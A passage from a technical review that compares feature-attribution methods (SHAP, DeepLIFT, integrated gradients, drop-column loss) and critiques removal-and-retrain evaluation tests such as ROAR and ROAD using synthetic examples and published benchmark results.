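| X2 | No | No | 0 |
| X3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| X4 | Yes | Yes | 0.02 |
| X5 | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |

The team generated 10,000 rows, trained a linear model with interaction terms and a random forest on 70% of the rows, and computed the scores on the other 30%. Both models explained more than 99% of the variance. Drop-column loss correctly singled out X5, and conditional SAGE correctly identified X3, X4 and X5 as features that carry information about the outcome.

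X4 and X5 have identical roles in the formula, and strictly speaking both are conditionally relevant, though Ewald and colleagues describe only X5 that way. X4's drop-column loss is only 1% of X5's, so someone who used this score to reconstruct the formula would probably miss X4.

Marginal SAGE gave similar results to conditional SAGE for the random forest, but for the linear model it gave most features negative scores. The linear model includes the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, whose two parts stop canceling when marginal SAGE draws one of the features separately. This model was more accurate than the random forest, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible marginal scores.

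The simulation didn't include a neural network, DeepLIFT or SHAP values for single predictions. Paillard and colleagues tested how well drop-column loss and SAGE recover relevant features from neural networks, but left out DeepLIFT. None of these studies compares drop-column loss, DeepLIFT and SHAP on the same networks, so there is no direct evidence about which is best at finding the features known to be relevant.

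### Measuring the network's response directly

Two studies from 2026 define the correct answer by changing a feature and measuring the response. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between features that determine the label and features that influence the network, and test only for the second kind. In their test on tabular data, three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

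0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) > 0.6.

In this test, a feature's true importance is defined as the change in the network's output when the feature falls by one step. On a scale of similarity to this true importance, where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient scored 0.980, integrated gradients 0.642, DeepLIFT 0.636 and Kernel SHAP 0.601.

The gradient's success is expected, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and the team defined importance in almost exactly that way. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP compared each input with a reference of zero, which can give a different ranking. At x1 = x3 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, lowering x1 by one step reduces the sum by 0.00006, while lowering x2 by one step reduces it by about 0.003, so x2 matters far more by the team's definition. But setting x1 to zero lowers the sum from 0.80 to 0.30 and changes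 the label, while setting x2 to zero lowers the sum only to 0.625 and leaves the label the same. The ranking for small changes and the ranking for a comparison with zero are both correct.

Kernel SHAP's low score is probably not due to its small sample size of 25. Three features have only six subsets besides the empty and full sets, and 25 draws usually include all six.

The study also used silhouettes of artificial birds. The team measured the importance of a wing or beak by removing it from the image and recording the change in the network's output. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered images resembled ones the network was trained on.

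Here, which method scored higher depended on the measure. On the similarity scale, DeepLIFT scored 0.380 and Kernel SHAP 0.342, a small gap given how much the scores varied between images. On a measure of how well the scores separate important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance, DeepLIFT scored 0.555 and Kernel SHAP 0.848. For Kernel SHAP, the team had divided the images into regions that separated the bird from the background. This gave it an advantage on the second measure even when it assigned credit to the wrong part of the bird.

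In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. The features are 32,768 numbers that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, uses to represent the model's internal state. Most of these numbers are zero for any one text. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from them whether a movie review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers.

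To create cases with a known cause, they added a clause that expressed a sentiment to 100 neutral sentences, and in 100 others they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. The chance that SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one was 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The team suggests that a deletion changes many features, each too little to detect. SHAP's comparison with the average may also contribute. Most of these features are zero in most sentences, so a feature that drops to zero after a deletion is close to its average and gets a small attribution. An analyst looking for what is missing from an input may do better to compare it directly with a version that contains the missing part.

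Another test showed that methods can agree with each other and still predict poorly what changing a feature will do. The team changed 116 features one at a time and measured how far each change shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and no significant correlation with their direction.

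SHAP explained the classifiers, while the team measured the effects on GPT-2 itself. A classifier can use features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses the next word, so the weak correlation isn't necessarily an error in SHAP.

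## Tests that remove top-ranked features and retrain

Nobody knows the correct feature ranking for real data, but researchers can test a method by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the network's accuracy falls. A larger fall counts in the method's favor, but what it means depends on how they delete the features and whether they retrain the network afterward.

### Deletion without retraining

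In the simplest version, the researcher keeps the trained network, replaces the top-ranked pixels of each test image with a neutral value, first a few and then more, and runs the network on the altered images. Shrikumar and colleagues' digit-erasing test of DeepLIFT worked this way.

The network has never seen such images, however, so its accuracy may fall because they look strange and not because they lack information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, the network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful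 information was still there.

The effect is smaller when fewer pixels are missing. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, blurred up to 20% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and estimated that the images' unnatural look caused at most about a tenth of the fall for each of the four gradient-based methods they tested. All four methods beat a random ranking. Gevaert and colleagues limit their deletion test to 15% of the pixels to keep this effect small. In their benchmark, which covers eight datasets and several other measures, Deep SHAP didn't always do better than DeepLIFT, although it takes more computation.

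### The ROAR procedure

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Train a network on the original data.
2. Use the attribution method to score every feature of every training and test example.
3. In each example, replace the highest-scoring features, such as the top 10%, with their average value.
4. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training data.
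5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with larger shares of the features and with several random seeds.
7. Do the same with a random ranking, for comparison.

The new network can learn that the replacement value carries no information, so a drop in its accuracy should reflect the information lost. With images, step 3 deletes different pixels from each image. With tables, researchers can instead average the scores into one ranking and delete the same columns from every row.

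Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features without retraining the model. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove the four informative features, which showed that the ranking was wrong.

However, the fall without retraining may not have been just an artifact. All 16 features contain the same random disturbance, so a linear model can use the 12 as suppressor variables, like the second microphone in the previous section. If the original model did this, it relied on features that ROAR treats as unimportant.

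### The image experiments

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, one of bird photographs and one of food photographs. They trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of deleted pixels. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet. For a good method, accuracy should be low in the first column and high in the second.

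| Ranking | Top 90% deleted | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector that ignores the network | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad, with gradients | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random deletion, and did so on the other two datasets as well when 90% of the pixels were missing. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were the exceptions. Both add random noise to the image 15 times and compute the scores each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, was no better than a random ranking.

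The second column is evidence against the conclusion that the popular methods are useless. Retraining on only the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest gave an accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 63.6% for random pixels. Retraining on the lowest-ranked 10%, which remain after the top 90% are removed, gave 68.2%. Pixels at both ends of the ranking were therefore more informative than random ones. The low end contains the most negative attributions, and a strongly negative pixel can be as informative as a strongly positive one.

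Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify this as a major cause of ROAR's surprising results. Suppose a photograph shows a tiger whose stripes are stronger evidence for a zebra than for a tiger. The stripes can get a negative attribution for "tiger", so ROAR leaves them in the image. Once the other evidence is gone, the new network can learn to recognize tigers by their stripes. Cai and colleagues also ranked features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. When they deleted the top 90% according to integrated gradients, accuracy was 6% lower than after random deletion. Hooker and colleagues had also found that squaring the scores before ranking made the three basic methods slightly better than random.

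The original experiments didn't include DeepLIFT or SHAP. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied ROAR to Deep SHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For all three methods, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 and notes that the method satisfies completeness, so satisfying completeness doesn't guarantee a good result on this test.

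### The shape of the deleted area

The methods that did well on CIFAR-10 tended to produce smooth attribution maps, in which neighboring pixels get similar scores. After its maps were smoothed, the 2021 paper's own method improved to match the best ROAR results.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that smoothness alone can improve a ROAR result. They deleted 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 62% when they deleted scattered random pixels and 5% when they deleted a single random rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighboring pixels, but a large rectangle can hide the whole bird.

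They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This result weakens the case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two seemed to delete whole objects while the other methods deleted more scattered pixels, so part of their advantage may come from the shape of the deleted area.

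The shape of the deleted region can also distort the result in the opposite direction, by revealing the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR deletes it. The retrained network can still answer perfectly, because the gap is where the object was. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good method fails the test.

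A network trained on CIFAR-10 using only the patterns of deleted pixels, with no image content, reached almost 80% accuracy for one method. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

One version of the test makes deleted pixels hard to recognize by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. Direct neighbors count twice as much as diagonal ones. The test can delete either the most important or the least important pixels first, and each order produces a ranking of attribution methods. When a fixed color replaced the deleted pixels, as is usual, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01. With the noisy weighted average, the correlation rose to 0.61.

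Retraining also made much less difference. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings of the methods with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore skip the retraining and call their test ROAD, for remove and debias. It took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. However, Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD results too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

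Neither problem arises when a researcher deletes the same columns from every row of a table, because every example is then missing the same features.

### What ROAR rewards

Even without these distortions, ROAR doesn't test whether a ranking describes the original network. When the same features are removed from every row, the rise in the retrained network's loss is the joint drop-column loss of those features. ROAR therefore gives better scores to rankings that put every copy of a strong signal near the top.

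For example, suppose columns A and B are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, C is independent of both, and all three have a variance of 1. The outcome is 2·A + C plus noise, and the network has learned 2·a + c, so it ignores B. Marginal SHAP and DeepLIFT with a mean reference both rank the features A, C, B, which accurately reflects what the network uses. The table shows how much the squared error rises in three tests of the top two features, assuming every retrained network reaches the best possible prediction.

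| Ranking | Top two deleted, no retraining | Top two deleted, retrained (ROAR) | Only top two kept, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 5 | 1.08 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

The ranking A, B, C gets by far the best ROAR result, although the original network doesn't use B. If A and C are removed, the new network can use B to recover most of the signal, but it can't if A and B are removed. Conditional SAGE produces the ranking A, B, C, with scores of 2.04 for A, 1.96 for B and 1 for C. Ranking the features by their individual drop-column losses gives C, A, B. The test then deletes A and C, as it does for the accurate ranking, so the result is the same 1.08.

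The test without retraining correctly scores A, C, B above the other two rankings in the table. The test that keeps the top two features does too, but it scores B, C, A almost as well because B can replace A in a new network. A ranking does well on this second test if its top two features include each signal once, regardless of which copy the original network used.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because a retrained network can use different parts of the input. They argue that ROAR can therefore only assess attributions that describe the data. Song and colleagues prove that a ranking with no information about the network can get a better ROAR result than one that reveals exactly which feature is supposed to matter. In their example, the outcome equals the first of two independent features. A ranking that always puts this feature first gets a better result than one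 that changes with the model, because the changing ranking scores worse whenever it puts the other feature first.

Hooker and colleagues recognized that accuracy might not fall until every copy of a feature was gone. They tested several deletion levels, hoping that a sudden drop would reveal a group of copies. This works if the ranking deletes all the copies well before it has deleted everything else. In the example above, the accurate ranking deletes B only at the end.

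Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and retraining only the network's final layer. The hidden layers don't change, so the result depends more on the original network and less on what a new one could learn. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this test takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining. Hooker and colleagues had found the keep-and-retrain test less useful because most methods got similar results.

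### Near-ties on tables and molecules

Katakam, whose synthetic tasks appear in the previous section, also applied ROAR to two real tables. Adult Income has 45,222 people and 104 columns, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. Credit Default has 30,000 credit card customers and 23 columns. For each method, he ranked the columns by their average absolute attribution over the training rows, replaced the values in the top-ranked 5% to 50% of columns with each column's average, and retrained. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of columns replaced, so a lower score is better.

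| Method | Adult Income | Credit Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The five methods' results differ by at most 0.007 on Adult Income and 0.009 on Credit Default. Katakam concludes that the methods identify comparably important features. But the results don't include a random ranking, so they can't show that any method did better than chance.

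Removing columns also lowered accuracy only slightly on average, which left little room for the methods to differ. Dividing the areas by the 50% range gives an average accuracy of 79% to 80% on Adult Income, compared with 81.5% for the network with every column. On Credit Default, the average was 75% to 77%, compared with 77.4% for the full network. About 78% of the customers in that dataset didn't default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would be at least as accurate as the full network. A measure that uses the predicted probabilities, such as log loss, might have separated the methods better.

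Redundancy could also hide differences. Adult Income uses one-hot columns for variables such as marital status, so the network can usually infer a missing column from the others. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients on tabular data. It suggests a similar explanation for a case in which deleting the variables ranked most important reduced accuracy about as much as deleting lower-ranked ones.

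Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, found that methods with clearly different scores nearly tied. They trained neural networks, random forests and support vector machines to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein, for ten proteins. The 2,048 features indicate which small chemical structures are present. For each model, they compared Kernel SHAP with a method designed for that type of model (Deep SHAP for the neural networks).

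Scores from most pairs of methods were weakly correlated. The clearest exception was the random forest, where Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP had a correlation of 0.97. For molecules that act on the protein, Kernel SHAP concentrated 90% of the total attribution in less than 20% of the features, while Deep SHAP spread it over more than 30%. Yet when the researchers deleted features and retrained, Kernel SHAP and the specialized methods gave similar accuracy.

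Lamens and Bajorath call this test ROAR, but they deleted the least important features first, which makes it a keep-and-retrain test. Accuracy remained stable until about 2,000 of the 2,048 features were gone, whereas it fell much sooner with random deletion, so the methods did find useful features. But if many different sets of about 50 features can support reasonable predictions, two methods can select different sets and do equally well, as A and B can in the example above. The similar curves therefore don't show that the methods agree, or which of them better describes the original network.

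In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network to predict deaths in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive care stays. According to the review *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, the attribution methods they compared included DeepLIFT, SHAP and integrated gradients. ArchDetect, a method from research on feature interactions, had the best ROAR results on every network. None of the comparisons described here included drop-column loss.

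Hospital records contain a lot of overlapping information. For models that needed a plain table, Meng and colleagues summarized each repeated measurement by its minimum, maximum and mean, which are usually strongly correlated. A method could do well in a removal test on such a table by ranking all three summaries of a few vital signs highly, even if the network relied on only one of the three.
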